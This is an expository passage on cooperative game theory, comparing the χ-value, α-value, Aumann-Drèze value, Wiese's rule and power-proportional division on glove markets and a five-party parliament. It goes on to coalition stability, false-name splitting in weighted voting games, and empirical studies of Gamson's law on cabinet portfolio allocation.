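Abe asks how a player's outside options enter its χ-value, which Casajus's formula doesn't make obvious. He defines a player's outside option claim as its Shapley value in the whole game minus its Aumann-Drèze value. A's claim is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. B's is 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3, because B's position is weaker in the whole market than in the pair. C's claim is 1/6, but C is alone in its coalition, so no other member can transfer that amount to it.

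Each player's claim is their share of the gains that cross union boundaries. The glove game breaks down into three simpler games. The one that needs only A and B lies inside their union, so it doesn't count towards the claims. The other two cross the boundary. A and C equally split the gain of 1 in the game that needs only them, and all three players equally split the correction of −1. A's claim is therefore 1/2 − 1/3, and B's is −1/3.

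Abe shows that this is the only measure that meets four conditions. First, claims are zero if no group earns anything. Second, the claims add up to the difference between what everyone could earn in a single union and what the separate unions earn. The other two conditions apply when a group's members become able to produce more together, in a way that no smaller group could. Third, claims outside the group stay the same, and fourth, all the members' claims change by the same amount. The fourth condition excludes some plausible alternatives, such as dividing each gain equally between the unions involved before dividing it among their members, which would make A's claim depend on how the outsiders had grouped themselves.

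Each member of a union then collects its claim from every other member and pays every other member's claim. A collects 1/6 from B. B's claim is −1/3, so A receives another 1/3 by paying it, for a net gain of 1/2. The α-value adds this gain to the equal split, which leaves A with 1 and B with nothing, as in the core. The χ-value first divides the transfer by the number of members, here two, so A gains only 1/4 and the split is 3/4 and 1/4. In general, the χ-value is a weighted average of the α-value and the Aumann-Drèze value, in which the α-value's weight is one divided by the size of the union.

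The α-value can be even harsher than the core. In the market with two left gloves and four right ones, the owner of a left glove has a claim of 11/15 − 1/2 = 7/30, and a partner with a right glove has a claim of 2/15 − 1/2 = −11/30. The transfer between them is 0.6, so the left-glove owner gets 1.1 and the partner gets −0.1. Nobody would agree to pay for supplying half of the pair. In larger markets with the same proportions, the Shapley values approach the core's 1 and 0, so the α-value approaches 1.5 and −0.5. Abe presents the α-value as an extreme against which to measure other rules, and counting outside options "fully" in his sense is clearly not a reason to adopt a rule.

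Abe correctly concludes that the χ-value counts a smaller fraction of the full adjustment in larger unions, but A's alternatives matter no less against B when the union is larger. Suppose the hat owner joins A and B. Under the α-value, A receives its claim twice, once from each of the other members, and its lead over B rises from 1 to 3/2. Under the χ-value, A's lead stays at 1/2. The smaller fraction only cancels the extra transfers that the α-value creates when another member joins.

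However, the χ-value and Wiese's rule treat B moderately only because the market has three people in it. Both become more extreme as the market grows. Under Wiese's rule, a right-glove owner who has found a partner gets 0.853 when there are 10 right gloves and 20 left ones, and 0.973 when there are 100 and 200. Joachim Rosenmüller conjectured that the results of Wiese's rule approach the core as the market grows. The χ-value keeps the difference between Shapley values, so it approaches the core whenever they do.

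None of these rules takes into account how the outsiders have grouped themselves. Casajus and Kohl find this acceptable, since members who are dividing their union's earnings need not treat the existing groups as fixed. For A and B, C therefore counts as much after signing a contract with someone else as before. If C can't get out of the contract, it would be better to remove C from the game before computing anything.

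### When a null player has to pay

When A forms a union with the hat owner, a rule that rewards A's alternatives makes the hat owner pay an amount that depends on the rule. Suppose C was never in the market, so only A and B could make a pair.

The χ-value makes the hat owner pay 1/4. Casajus and Kohl explain the amount as a refund. A gives up its Shapley value of 1/2 by staying in this union, so A and the hat owner each contribute 1/4 to compensate A. Wiese's rule makes the hat owner pay only 1/6, the probability that the players arrive in the order B, A, hat owner. Under the α-value, the hat owner pays the full 1/2. No formula can avoid such payments as long as every union divides exactly its own worth and the member with better alternatives always gets more.

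The χ-value can also give a share to someone who contributes nothing. If A, B and the hat owner form a union and C is outside, the members' Shapley values leave 1/6 of the glove money, which the χ-value splits equally among the three. The hat owner gets 1/18, and A and B would each get 1/36 more without the hat owner in the union.

A less artificial case comes from the German opinion poll of February 2010 that Wiese analyses. On those figures, the Christian Democrats had a majority with either the Greens or the Social Democrats. The Free Democrats mattered only in an alliance with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and their Shapley value was 2/60, or about 0.03. If they joined a government of Christian Democrats and Greens, the χ-value would give them 10/72, or about 0.14. Proportional division would give them about 0.05, and the Aumann-Drèze value would give them nothing. It is hard to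 see why a party with so little power should get about four times its Shapley value for joining a government that already has a majority.

Casajus and La Mura respond with the conditional Shapley value, which counts outside options only in unions that earn something. Under this rule, a null player always gets nothing, and A and the hat owner both get nothing when they form a union. According to Abe, the rule extends the splitting condition to a requirement called relative splitting. Like proportional division, the rule applies only to monotonic games.

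This seems the right way to treat A and the hat owner, because the hat owner owes A nothing for A's bad choice of partner or bad luck. However, Aumann and Drèze's uniqueness proof, which Alonso-Meijide and colleagues adapt to monotonic games, implies that a rule that protects the hat owner and still counts C cannot satisfy both additivity and the equal treatment of interchangeable members. Proportional division violates additivity, and it is hard to imagine A and B preferring to give up equal treatment.

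### Keeping the ratio or keeping the difference

The table compares the main rules. In each cell, the stronger player's share comes first. The last column covers the market without C, where A has formed a union with the hat owner.

| Rule | A and B | Largest party and one partner | Largest party and two partners | A and the hat owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Drèze value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0 |
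| Wiese value | 2/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 7/10, 3/20, 3/20 | 1/6, −1/6 |
| χ-value | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/4, −1/4 |
| α-value | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, −1/2 |
| Proportional, Shapley weights | 4/5, 1/5 | 6/7, 1/7 | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 0 |
| Proportional, Banzhaf weights | 3/4, 1/4 | 7/8, 1/8 | 7/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 0, 0 |

The Aumann-Drèze value, the χ-value and the α-value give the same shares when the largest party governs with two partners. Each member's Shapley value in the whole parliament is 1/15 lower than its share inside the government, so the three members have equal claims and the transfers cancel. The largest party has better alternatives than its partners, but its share inside the government already reflects an advantage of the same size.

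Keeping the difference has practical advantages when people divide money. Suppose A and B sell gloves in one market and A's umbrella in the market with the shoes. Under the χ-value, A gets 3/4 from each sale, or 3/2 if they combine the two, so they have no reason to argue about what counts as a single deal. The χ-value also satisfies covariance, so if one of them would bring extra income to any group, that person keeps it. If the buyer of their gloves leaves a tip, they split it equally.

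The χ-value also gives a weak but necessary partner a larger share than proportional division does. With one right glove and $k$ left ones, B gets $1/(2k)$ under the χ-value and $1/(k^2+1)$ under proportional division. With eight left gloves, those shares are 1/16 and 1/65. Wiese's rule gives B even more, $1/(k+1)$, or 1/9 in this example. B's share falls under all three rules as the number of left gloves grows, but under proportional division it falls roughly as the inverse square of that number.

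Proportional division works better when some members contribute little or nothing. It never gives anyone a negative share in a monotonic game, which matters more for ministries than for gloves, since nobody can hold a negative number of ministries. It also gives little to an unnecessary partner with little power elsewhere, so a dispensable party can't claim an equal part of the remainder merely by being in the government.

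Neither approach guarantees a player what it could earn alone. When A sells the umbrella in a union with B, A gets 3/4 of the price under the χ-value and 5/6 under Wiese's rule, which is more than the 2/3 under proportional division but less than the full price it could earn alone. The χ-value does apply to games that aren't monotonic, such as the one with Max, Onno and Ada, where all three together are worth only 2. Its results there can still be strange. In the version of the parliament where no group wins if it contains both the largest party and the 50-seat party it refuses, a government of the four smaller parties would give the refused party −1/8 of the ministries and each of its partners 3/8. This is milder than the fourfold share that the proportional formula produced, but a party can't hold a negative number of ministries.

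The χ-value also calls for caution as a description of bargaining because its formula is the same as the Nash bargaining solution for two people dividing money, with Shapley values as the disagreement payoffs. *Nash bargaining, Shapley threats, and outside options* (Casajus and Tutić 2013) develops a weighted version of the rule that can treat the members' outside options symmetrically or asymmetrically, and applies it to apex games like the five-party parliament. The comparison with Nash makes the equal split of the remainder look natural, but it also opens the rule to an objection from the outside option principle, under which the value of leaving is only a lower bound on a share. If A could collect 2/3 elsewhere, B would only need to match it, and they would settle on 2/3 and 1/3. If A could not, 2/3 is a judgement about A's position in the market rather than a threat, and B can ask why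 the bargaining should start there.

For A and B, the χ-value is still the easiest of these rules to defend if both accept that C should count. Both are necessary, they have money to divide, and they may well do business again. The rule is harder to defend for a government with a dispensable partner, because that party gets an equal share of the remainder for little more than being present.

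## Checking whether the coalition will hold

A rule for dividing ministries also affects who governs. If the five parties know the rule in advance, each can work out what it would get in every possible government and choose its partners accordingly.

Suppose all the parties expect proportional division with Shapley weights. A smaller party would get 1/7 of the ministries in a government with the largest party alone, 1/8 if another smaller party joined them, and less if more joined. If the four smaller parties governed together, each would get 1/4. They therefore leave out the largest party, which gets nothing despite having 6/10 of the power.

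The four-party government is stable as long as everyone follows the division rule, because the largest party could break it up only by winning over at least one member, whose share would drop from 1/4 to 1/7 or less. No government that includes the largest party is stable, because all four smaller parties would gain by forming their own. Banzhaf weights strengthen their motive, since the largest party's sole partner would then get 1/8.

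Under proportional division, a governing party's share is its own power divided by the total power of the government. Every party with any power therefore prefers, among the governments it could join, the one whose members have the least power in total. The four smaller parties have 4/10 between them, while any government with the largest party has at least 7/10. If ten small parties faced a large one under the same conditions, a small party would get 1/46 as the large party's partner and 1/10 in an alliance of all ten. The smaller parties gain more by excluding the largest party the more power the index assigns to it.

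Ignoring outside options doesn't solve the problem. Under the Aumann-Drèze value, a small party gets 1/2 if it governs with the largest party alone, so it will leave the four-party alliance to do so. But the largest party can then raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by switching to two of the parties left out. Those two get 1/6 each and would do better in the four-party alliance, so the cycle can begin again.

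Karos (2013), in *Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices*, proved that if parties divide ministries by their power inside the government, no government is stable in any parliament of this type with at least three small parties. This is true under both the Shapley-Shubik and the Banzhaf index. Shenoy had found in 1979 that the version with three small parties is the only voting game with up to four players that has no stable coalition under the Shapley-Shubik index.

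The small players can hold together if the strong side consists of several people who all need a share. In an example from Karos, drug dealers can control a market only if a bribed police officer tells them when raids will happen. If there are four officers and one dealer, an officer who takes the bribe has half the power in the resulting coalition, compared with a quarter if the four officers stay together. If controlling the market takes three dealers, a corrupt officer has only a quarter of the power, and so has no reason to betray the other three.

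### If the largest party can make a better offer

The largest party could offer more than the rule allows. If it offers the 10-seat party 1/3 of the ministries and keeps 2/3, both do better than under the four-party alliance. The other three small parties can respond by offering the 10-seat party 2/5 and taking 1/5 each. The largest party can then offer 1/4 to one of those three.

This bidding has no end because no party is indispensable. In any division of the ministries, at least one party gets something, and the other four have enough seats to govern without it. They can throw it out and share its ministries, so all four gain. The core is therefore empty. In the glove market the bidding did end, with A taking everything, because B and C can't earn anything without A.

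A coalition can therefore be stable in one sense but not in another. It is stable under a fixed rule if no group can leave, apply the same rule to its own earnings and make all its members better off. It is stable against free offers if no group can leave and make all its members better off, however it divides its earnings. Under proportional division, A and B's partnership is stable in the first sense, because A would also get 4/5 with C, but not in the second, because C could offer A 9/10. Casajus and Kohl use the first definition in their lecture and stress that it compares only the shares the rule would produce.

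The first test suits the regional government that funds joint projects between firms, because the government can impose a rule on them. It suits political parties only if custom or distrust keeps them from making a better offer. The calculation that excludes the largest party is therefore a reason to be wary of adopting proportional division as a binding rule, but it is a poor forecast of what parties would do without one.

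*Two-Stage Bargaining with Reversible Coalitions* gives a different forecast for games like the five-party parliament. In its model, the parties first agree on who will govern and then negotiate the shares. If those talks break down, they can form a different government. Any minimal winning coalition may form under these rules, so the largest party is sometimes left out, but not always. The largest party does better than it would if the parties settled the government and the shares at the same time.

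The parties' expected payoffs in this model equal the per capita nucleolus. A group's complaint is what it could earn minus what its members get, divided by the number of members, and the per capita nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. In the five-party parliament, it gives the largest party 6/10 and the others 1/10 each, the same as their Shapley values. The complaint is then (1 − 7/10)/2 = 0.15 for the largest party and one partner, and (1 − 4/10)/4 = 0.15 for the four smaller parties together.

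The 6/10 is an average over the governments that might form. It would result, for example, if the largest party governed four times out of five and took 3/4 of the ministries each time. A party can therefore accept 6/10 as an accurate measure of its prospects and still expect a different share once in government.

In *Bargaining and Power*, Karos (2013) lets the members of each coalition renegotiate how much power each has. Under very weak conditions, some set of power figures stays the same after renegotiation, and with those figures there is a coalition that no single player wants to leave for another. Stability against groups of players is harder to achieve and, in games like the five-party parliament, requires further conditions.

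### Stable coalitions under the χ-value

Casajus proved that every coalition game has at least one coalition structure that is stable under the χ-value. The proof is short enough to carry out by hand. A player's χ-value is its Shapley value, which is the same in every union, plus an equal part of the union's surplus or shortfall. So all players compare possible unions by the same figure, the surplus per member:

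$$\Delta(S) = \frac{v(S) - \sum_{j \in S}\varphi_j(v)}{|S|}.$$

The first union is the group with the highest surplus per member, so none of its members can do better elsewhere. The next union is the best group among the remaining players by the same measure. Its members might do better in a group with someone from the first union, but that person would gain nothing by moving. The process repeats until every player has a place.

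A player's χ-value doesn't depend on how the players outside its union group themselves, so the players in the first union don't need to guess how the others will respond if that union forms.

In the glove market, A and B together have a surplus of 1/12 each, as do A and C. All three together have no surplus, and anyone alone has a shortfall, so A pairs with either B or C and the other is left alone. In the parliament, the largest party and one partner have a surplus of 0.15 each, and adding a second partner reduces it to 1/15 each. The four smaller parties together also have a surplus of 0.15 each.

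A small party therefore gets 1/10 + 0.15 = 1/4 whether it governs with the largest party or with the other three small ones, and both kinds of government are stable. The small parties have no reason to prefer either, but the largest party gets 3/4 in one and nothing in the other. It could break the tie by offering a small party one extra ministry, but that would violate the rule. The tie doesn't depend on the particular seat numbers, because with $n$ small parties in the same position, each gets $1/n$ either way.

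| Rule | Small party's share with the largest party alone | With the largest party and one other | In the four-party alliance | Stable governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Drèze value | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | None |
| Wiese value | 1/4 | 3/20 | 1/4 | Largest party and one partner, or the alliance |
| χ-value | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | Largest party and one partner, or the alliance |
| Proportional, Shapley weights | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1/4 | The alliance |
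| Proportional, Banzhaf weights | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/4 | The alliance |

The χ-value guarantees that some stable structure exists, but this is a limited advantage because other rules do the same in monotonic games. The same construction works for proportional division in these games if one chooses the group with the highest earnings per unit of power instead of the highest surplus per member. Casajus and La Mura also prove that stable structures exist under the conditional Shapley value in every monotonic game. The rules differ in which coalitions they make stable, and in this respect the χ-value is clearly better for the largest party.

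Stable coalitions aren't guaranteed to exist when players can have any preferences about whom to join. Barberà and Gerber published an impossibility result of this kind in 2007, and Casajus (2008), in *On the stability of coalition structures*, explained why it only seems to conflict with his theorem. The χ-value largely prevents the usual cycles, because all members of a group agree on how good it is.

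Stability also resolves two complaints about the χ-value. The hat owner, who had to pay A, would leave. If the union has a surplus instead, the other members can raise their shares by removing the hat owner. A null player in a stable structure therefore neither pays nor receives anything.

Casajus and Kohl extend this reasoning to voting games with more than one minimal winning coalition, provided that two separate groups can't both win. In those games, every stable government under the χ-value is a minimal winning coalition, so it has no unnecessary partners. In the German poll of 2010, the χ-value gave the Free Democrats 0.14 of the ministries for joining a government that already had a majority. The Christian Democrats and the Greens would each gain 0.07 by leaving them out. This generous share gives the other two parties a reason not to invite the Free Democrats, but it remains hard to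 defend if the Free Democrats are already in the government and nobody can remove them.

### Posing as several players

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows who the players are. Suppose two people can earn 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them poses as two people and makes both seem indispensable, there appear to be three necessary players with a value of 1/3 each, and the impostor collects 2/3.

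In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) showed in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that in a game with $n$ players, a player who splits into two can multiply its Shapley-Shubik index by at most $2n/(n+1)$. With two players this limit is 4/3, which is the gain from 1/2 to 2/3, and it stays below 2 for any number of players.

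Splitting can also backfire, and in the worst case it divides the player's index by $(n+1)/2$. Suppose A has the only right glove and B has two left ones, so each would get 1/2 of the price of a pair. If B hands the spare glove to an invented C, this becomes the original glove market, and B's two identities get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. B loses here because A needs only one of the two identities, which makes them rivals. Splitting would raise B's share if A needed both.

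Aziz and colleagues consider such tricks virtually impossible to detect online, where agents may be anonymous. A political party can do the same openly by splitting before an election. If one of the 50-seat parties split into parties with 40 and 10 seats, there would be five small parties, each with a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/15, as when the 30-seat party split. The two new parties would have 2/15 between them, up from 1/10. In an alliance of all the small parties, they would get 2/5 of the ministries instead of 1/4, with the same 50 seats. If ministries were divided in proportion to seats, they would gain nothing by splitting.

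Whether a player gains by splitting in two can depend on the choice of index. Suppose one player has two votes, four others have one each, and five votes win. If the largest player splits into two players with one vote each, all six players are alike, so the two parts together have 1/3 of the power under either index. This is less than the 2/5 the player had before the split on the Shapley-Shubik index, but more than the 5/17, or about 0.29, it had on the Banzhaf index.

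A player can also lose power on the Banzhaf index by taking over another player's votes. For example, the quota may be 11, with one player holding six votes, another five, and five more one each. If the player with six votes takes over a one-vote player, its Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472. A takeover can never lower a player's Shapley-Shubik index, which is another reason to prefer Shapley weights for dividing a prize, since it would be absurd for a party to lose ministries by gaining seats.

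Checking whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard under both indices, so no known method is fast in every case, but this difficulty offers little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way of splitting one player's votes into two whole numbers. They found at least one profitable split in over 95.5 per cent of games under the Shapley-Shubik index and over 92.5 per cent under the Banzhaf index. Most individual splits left the player worse off, so a player who splits without calculating first will probably lose.

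### Software agents and large games

Computer scientists study these rules partly because software agents may have to form coalitions and divide the proceeds. In one approach, agents argue for larger shares by citing groups they could form with outsiders. Airiau and Sen, in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*, start from the kernel, an older test of whether two members, A and B, have equally strong claims against each other. A's claim against B is the most that any group with A but without B could earn beyond what its members now get. If A's claim is larger than B's, B pays A until the claims are equal or B has only what it could earn alone.

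Suppose A and B begin with 1/2 each. A and C could earn 1 together and now have 1/2 between them, so A's claim is 1/2. B can't earn anything without A and already has 1/2, so B's claim is −1/2. The difference between the claims is 1, and the standard procedure transfers half of it from B to A, which leaves B with nothing.

In the parliament, the same test gives the largest party and one partner 1/2 each. The largest party can cite a government with another small party, and its partner can cite the four-party alliance. Each alternative would earn 1/2 more than its members now get in total, so the claims balance. The test compares only each player's best alternative, so the largest party doesn't benefit here from having far more alternatives than its partner, which is why it scores higher on the power indices.

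Airiau and Sen were more concerned about agents who end up alone for the good of the group. In their example, agent 1 earns 4 alone, agents 2 and 3 earn 8 together, and agents 4 and 5 earn 10 together. No other arrangement earns more in total. Agent 1 and any one of the others could earn 10.5 together, but agent 1 gets only 4, while agents 4 and 5 get 5 each. Airiau and Sen therefore give up local efficiency and let agents make claims against members of other unions, so that agents 4 and 5 pay agent 1. They prove that these payments always converge to a division in which the claims balance.

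However, their test does little to narrow down the possible divisions in the glove market. It measures an agent's strength by its best claim in any group, and all three agents are equally strong under any division that gives B and C the same amount. Any such division therefore passes, including a split of 1/3 each.

Airiau and Sen propose something closer to power-proportional division, with a different measure of power, in *A fair payoff distribution for myopic rational agents*. Each agent knows what it would get under every possible coalition structure. Starting from a random structure, one agent at a time moves to the coalition that offers it the highest immediate payoff, if that coalition's members agree to admit it. An agent's strength is its long-run average payoff. The agents then adopt the structure with the highest total payoff and divide that total in proportion to their strengths.

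Every agent gets at least its long-run average under this scheme, but it may get less than it could earn alone. In one example, three agents have averages of 4.75, 2 and 2.25, and the best structure earns 11. The strongest agent gets 5.81 but would get at least 6 alone, so it has a reason to leave. A had a similar reason to leave the union that divided the price of the umbrella in proportion to power.

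The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable as agents are added. Eight agents can form 4,140 different coalition structures, and Airiau and Sen warn that the method may not suit ten or more. They suggest simulating the agents' moves instead of analysing every structure. The kernel requires fewer comparisons, but each agent still belongs to $2^{n-1}$ possible groups, which is 512 for ten agents and more than 500 million for thirty. Limiting the size of the groups considered reduces the work, but may miss the group that would give an agent its best argument.

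Exact power indices are also intractable in general, but they are manageable for most parliaments. When the numbers of votes are small, a computer can count how many groups of each size have each total number of votes, without listing the groups one by one. For larger games, one can draw random orders of arrival and record how often a player completes a winning group. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true Shapley-Shubik index with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

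$$k = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders. About 18,400 orders give an accuracy of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether there are ten players or a thousand. For their experiments, Aziz and colleagues wanted an accuracy of 0.001 and almost complete certainty, which takes about 6.1 million orders for each estimate.

Sampling works less well for the weakest players because the same error is a larger fraction of their index. An error of 0.01 is less than 2% of an index of 0.6 but 10% of an index of 0.1, and proportional division carries that relative error into the smaller party's share. Under the χ-value, a small party does exactly as well in the four-party alliance as it does governing with the largest party, but small sampling errors could make either option look slightly better.

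## How governing parties and laboratory bargainers divide

In most of Western Europe, parties that form a government divide the ministries roughly in proportion to their seats, so they can usually do it without estimating anybody's power. The sociologist William Gamson predicted something like this in 1961, when he proposed that people joining a coalition would expect each other to demand a share of the winnings proportional to the resources they brought. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin measured a party's resources by its seats in parliament and found that, in European governments, parties' shares of the ministries matched their shares of the coalition's seats almost one for one. Political scientists now call the pattern Gamson's law. Carroll and Cox (2007), in *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, quote Michael Laver's remark that it has "one of the highest non-trivial R-squared figures in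 political science", meaning that seats account for an unusually large part of the variation in ministries.

In the five-party parliament, the largest party holds 72 per cent of the 180 seats in a coalition with a 50-seat partner, so it would get 72 per cent of the ministries if the two divided them by seats. Dividing in proportion to Shapley-Shubik weights would give it 86 per cent, a difference of nearly three ministries out of 20. Its share by seats would rise to 81 per cent with the 30-seat party as its partner and 93 per cent with the 10-seat party. Its share by power would stay at 86 per cent, because the possible partners are equally powerful. The largest party therefore gives up far less to the 10-seat party than to the others if they divide by seats, but the same share to any partner if they divide by power.

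Carroll and Cox give a simpler example, in which three parties hold 44, 34 and 22 per cent of the seats. Any two of them have a majority, so all three are equally powerful. If the first and third govern together, the first gets 2/3 of the ministries when they are divided by seats but only 1/2 when they are divided by power. Modern bargaining models predict a division by power. In these models, seats should stop mattering once one allows for pivotality, which is a party's ability to complete alternative majorities, and perhaps for which party leads the talks. As Cutler et al. (2016) point out in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, Gamson offered no rival model of bargaining, so for decades the best-supported pattern in the field had no accepted explanation.

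### Seats and power in the same regression

Large parties tend to have more bargaining power, so a close match between ministries and seats doesn't prove that power is irrelevant. In 2006, Paul Warwick and James Druckman tried to separate the effects of seats and bargaining power, using coalition governments in 14 West European countries. They estimated how a party's share of the ministries varied with its share of the government's seats, holding bargaining power constant, and with its bargaining power, holding seats constant.

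Their preferred estimates were 0.63 to 0.71 for seats and 0.14 to 0.26 for power. A party with ten more percentage points of the government's seats than an equally powerful partner could expect six or seven more points of its ministries, while ten more points of power, with seats equal, would bring only one to three more. Still, parties with more power than their size would suggest were substantially more likely to get more than their proportional share. Warwick and Druckman called the much greater effect of seats the portfolio allocation paradox, a portfolio being a minister's area of responsibility.

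Some bargaining theorists object to including seats in the regression. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues left them out in 2005 because their theory predicts that seats have no effect of their own. Carroll and Cox describe the worry that, because seats are closely correlated with power, the regression may attribute power's effect to seats, when nobody had given a good reason why seats should matter. But leaving seats out because a theory says they are irrelevant assumes something the regression could test, and the regression would then attribute any effect of seats to power.

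A better reason for caution is that researchers can count a party's seats exactly but have to estimate its power. Studies of this kind usually measure power by voting weights, which reflect which groups of parties can win rather than how many seats each party holds. The five-party parliament, for example, works exactly as if the parties had 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and needed 4 to win. These weights ignore which parties refuse to govern together, even though one such refusal between two small parties raised the largest party's Shapley-Shubik index from 0.6 to 0.8. When a regression includes an accurate measure and a poor one, it tends to understate the importance of the poorly measured factor. The weak results for power may therefore be partly due to how researchers measure it.

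The weights also don't test proportional division in particular. In the five-party parliament, weights of 3 and 1 give the largest party 3/4 of the ministries in a coalition with one partner. The χ-value gives it the same share, whereas proportional division with Shapley weights gives it 6/7.

### A weaker and less regular pattern

Gamson's law now looks weaker than it did. In *Refining Gamson*, Martin and Vanberg (2026) studied 910 parties in 308 governments in 16 parliamentary democracies, and argued that most earlier research had used an unsuitable method. The usual method fits a straight line relating each party's share of the ministries to its share of the government's seats. On these data, the line predicts a ministry share of about 0.07 plus 0.80 times the seat share. For a coalition of the largest party and a 50-seat partner, it predicts shares of 0.65 and 0.29, which add up to 0.94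 and leave 6 per cent of the ministries unallocated.

Martin and Vanberg avoid this by working with ratios. In a government of two parties, they compare the logarithm of the ratio of ministries with the logarithm of the ratio of seats. In a larger government, they compare the smallest party with the geometric mean of all the others, then the next smallest with the geometric mean of those above it, and so on up to the last pair. Shares calculated in this way always add up to one. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two parties' ministries and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their seats, the average relationship is approximately

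$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{0.71}.$$

An exponent of 1 would match Gamson's law, and an exponent of 0 would give every party the same number of ministries. Martin and Vanberg convert the exponent of 0.71 to an effect of about 0.75 on the scale used in earlier studies, where the standard figure had been 0.80. With an effect of 0.75, a party with 4 per cent more seats gets about 3 per cent more ministries.

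The largest party has 2.6 times as many seats as a 50-seat partner. Raising 2.6 to the power 0.71 gives 1.97, so if the coalition followed the average pattern, the largest party would get about twice as many ministries as its partner, or 66 per cent of the total. The table compares this share with those under the other rules.

| Largest party's partner | By seats | Martin and Vanberg's average pattern | χ-value | Proportional, Shapley weights |
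|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-seat party | 72% | 66% | 75% | 86% |
| 30-seat party | 81% | 74% | 75% | 86% |
| 10-seat party | 93% | 86% | 75% | 86% |

With the 30-seat partner, the average pattern is almost the same as the χ-value, and with the 10-seat partner it matches proportional division by power. Both matches are coincidences, because the formula uses only seats, so one could easily mistake a small-party bonus for an effect of bargaining power. With the 50-seat partner, the average pattern is further from proportional division by power than Gamson's law is.

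The link between seats and ministries also varies a good deal between governments. When Martin and Vanberg let its strength differ from one government to another, 148 of the 308 governments had a significantly weaker link than the conventional estimate, and 17 had a significantly stronger one. Their 2020 analysis of the same governments used straight lines and found no such variation. They now attribute that result to the method, based on tests with simulated governments in which they knew the true strength of the link. Straight-line methods overstated it by about 0.13 when one party held most of the ministries, and almost entirely missed its variation between governments. Their new method did best in these tests, as expected, because they generated the simulated data from a model of the same form. The results for real governments are more persuasive. The conventional model's total squared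 error was 56 per cent higher than the new model's, although some of the improvement may come simply from letting the link vary.

This weakens the case that parties divide by seats, but it doesn't show that they divide by power instead. The variation could come from bargaining power, the value of particular ministries, policy concessions, or the skill of the negotiators. Martin and Vanberg's main model contains no measure of power. Adding one and checking whether it accounts for the differences between governments would be a much better test than noting that seats don't explain all the variation.

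### Why parties might go by seats

Carroll and Cox think some parties choose their division rule before the election, when they don't yet know how many seats they will have. Portugal's Democratic Alliance, for example, announced before the 1979 and 1980 elections that its members would campaign together and, if they won, govern together. After winning, they said they would divide the ministries by seats, and they did.

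Such allies have a good reason to reward parties for winning seats. A party that campaigns hard wins seats for itself and makes a majority for the alliance more likely. Its partners share that second benefit, so each party has an incentive to leave some of the work to the others. Suppose the 50-seat party could win three more seats from the 30-seat party. The same groups of parties could still win, so its power would be unchanged, and a division by power would give it nothing extra. A division by seats would raise its share in a coalition with the largest party from 27.8 to 29.0 per cent.

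In Carroll and Cox's model, the allies agree on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much seats will count:

$$\text{share} = \alpha \times \text{seat share} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{share expected from ordinary bargaining}.$$

In the example with three parties, if the first and third choose $\alpha = 1/2$, the first gets 7/12, halfway between 2/3 and 1/2. The model predicts that parties will divide more closely in proportion to their seats if they made a pact before the election. Carroll and Cox found strong support for this in West European governments from 1945 to 2000 and in a broader group of parliamentary governments from 1997 to 2003. The explanation depends on parties keeping their promises after the election, which Carroll and Cox argue they usually will, because a party that broke its word would lose future deals. The explanation also does not show why parties that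 made no pact should care about seats.

Cox (2021), in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson’s Law*, gives a more general explanation by reconsidering who the players are. Power indices treat each party as a single player, but a party's members can rebel. Cox assumes that nobody has a built-in advantage in bargaining and that the negotiations must include every actor, party or not, who could deprive the government of its majority.

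A crude count shows why this might lead to a division by seats. The largest party and the 10-seat party have 140 seats together and need 136, so any five members can bring the government down. The largest party can be split into 26 groups of five and its partner into two. If every such group gets an equal share of the ministries, the largest party gets 26/28 of them, or 93 per cent, which is exactly its share of the seats. With a 50-seat partner, the government has 180 seats, and it takes 45 members to bring it down. The largest party contains two separate groups of that size and its partner contains one, so the largest party gets 67 per cent of the ministries and its partner gets 33 per cent, which is more than the partner's 28 per cent of the seats.

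(The count doesn't always favour the smaller party. With a 30-seat partner it gives the largest party 83 per cent, slightly more than its share of the seats.)

Cox's model predicts that parties will divide ministries mostly by seats, with a bias towards small parties, and it fits the data better than the standard formula dating back to Browne and Franklin. He also predicted that parties would follow seats more closely where elections centre on individual candidates, and the evidence supported this. If Cox is right, Gamson's law and power-based division are less opposed than they seem. Power would still determine the shares, but some of it would belong to groups of members inside the parties, and a measure that treats each party as a single player would leave that part out. Anyone using a power index to divide ministries could therefore get a different result depending on whether the index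 treats the 130-seat party as one player or as 26.

Bargaining power may also affect what parties gain besides ministries. Martin and Vanberg (2020) argue that because supporters can easily see how many ministries their party gets, leaders accept a division in proportion to seats, which is simple to defend, and fight harder over less visible concessions. Cutler et al. also think that parties divide ministries proportionally, but to avoid further conflict after the difficult bargaining over policy. On either account, a party with strong alternatives could use them to get a law it wants without changing its share of the ministries. Counts of ministries are therefore good evidence of how parties divide ministries, but much poorer evidence of how well each party does out of the coalition as a whole.

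### Outside Western Europe

*Gamson going global?*, a study of coalition governments in 97 countries from 1966 to 2019, finds that Gamson's law doesn't hold reliably across countries. Each of its 1,551 observations covers one country in one year. The study compares the share of ministries held by the formateur, the party that puts the government together, with that party's share of the government's seats under three kinds of constitution. One of these is the semi-presidential system, in which voters elect a president but the government also needs the confidence of parliament.

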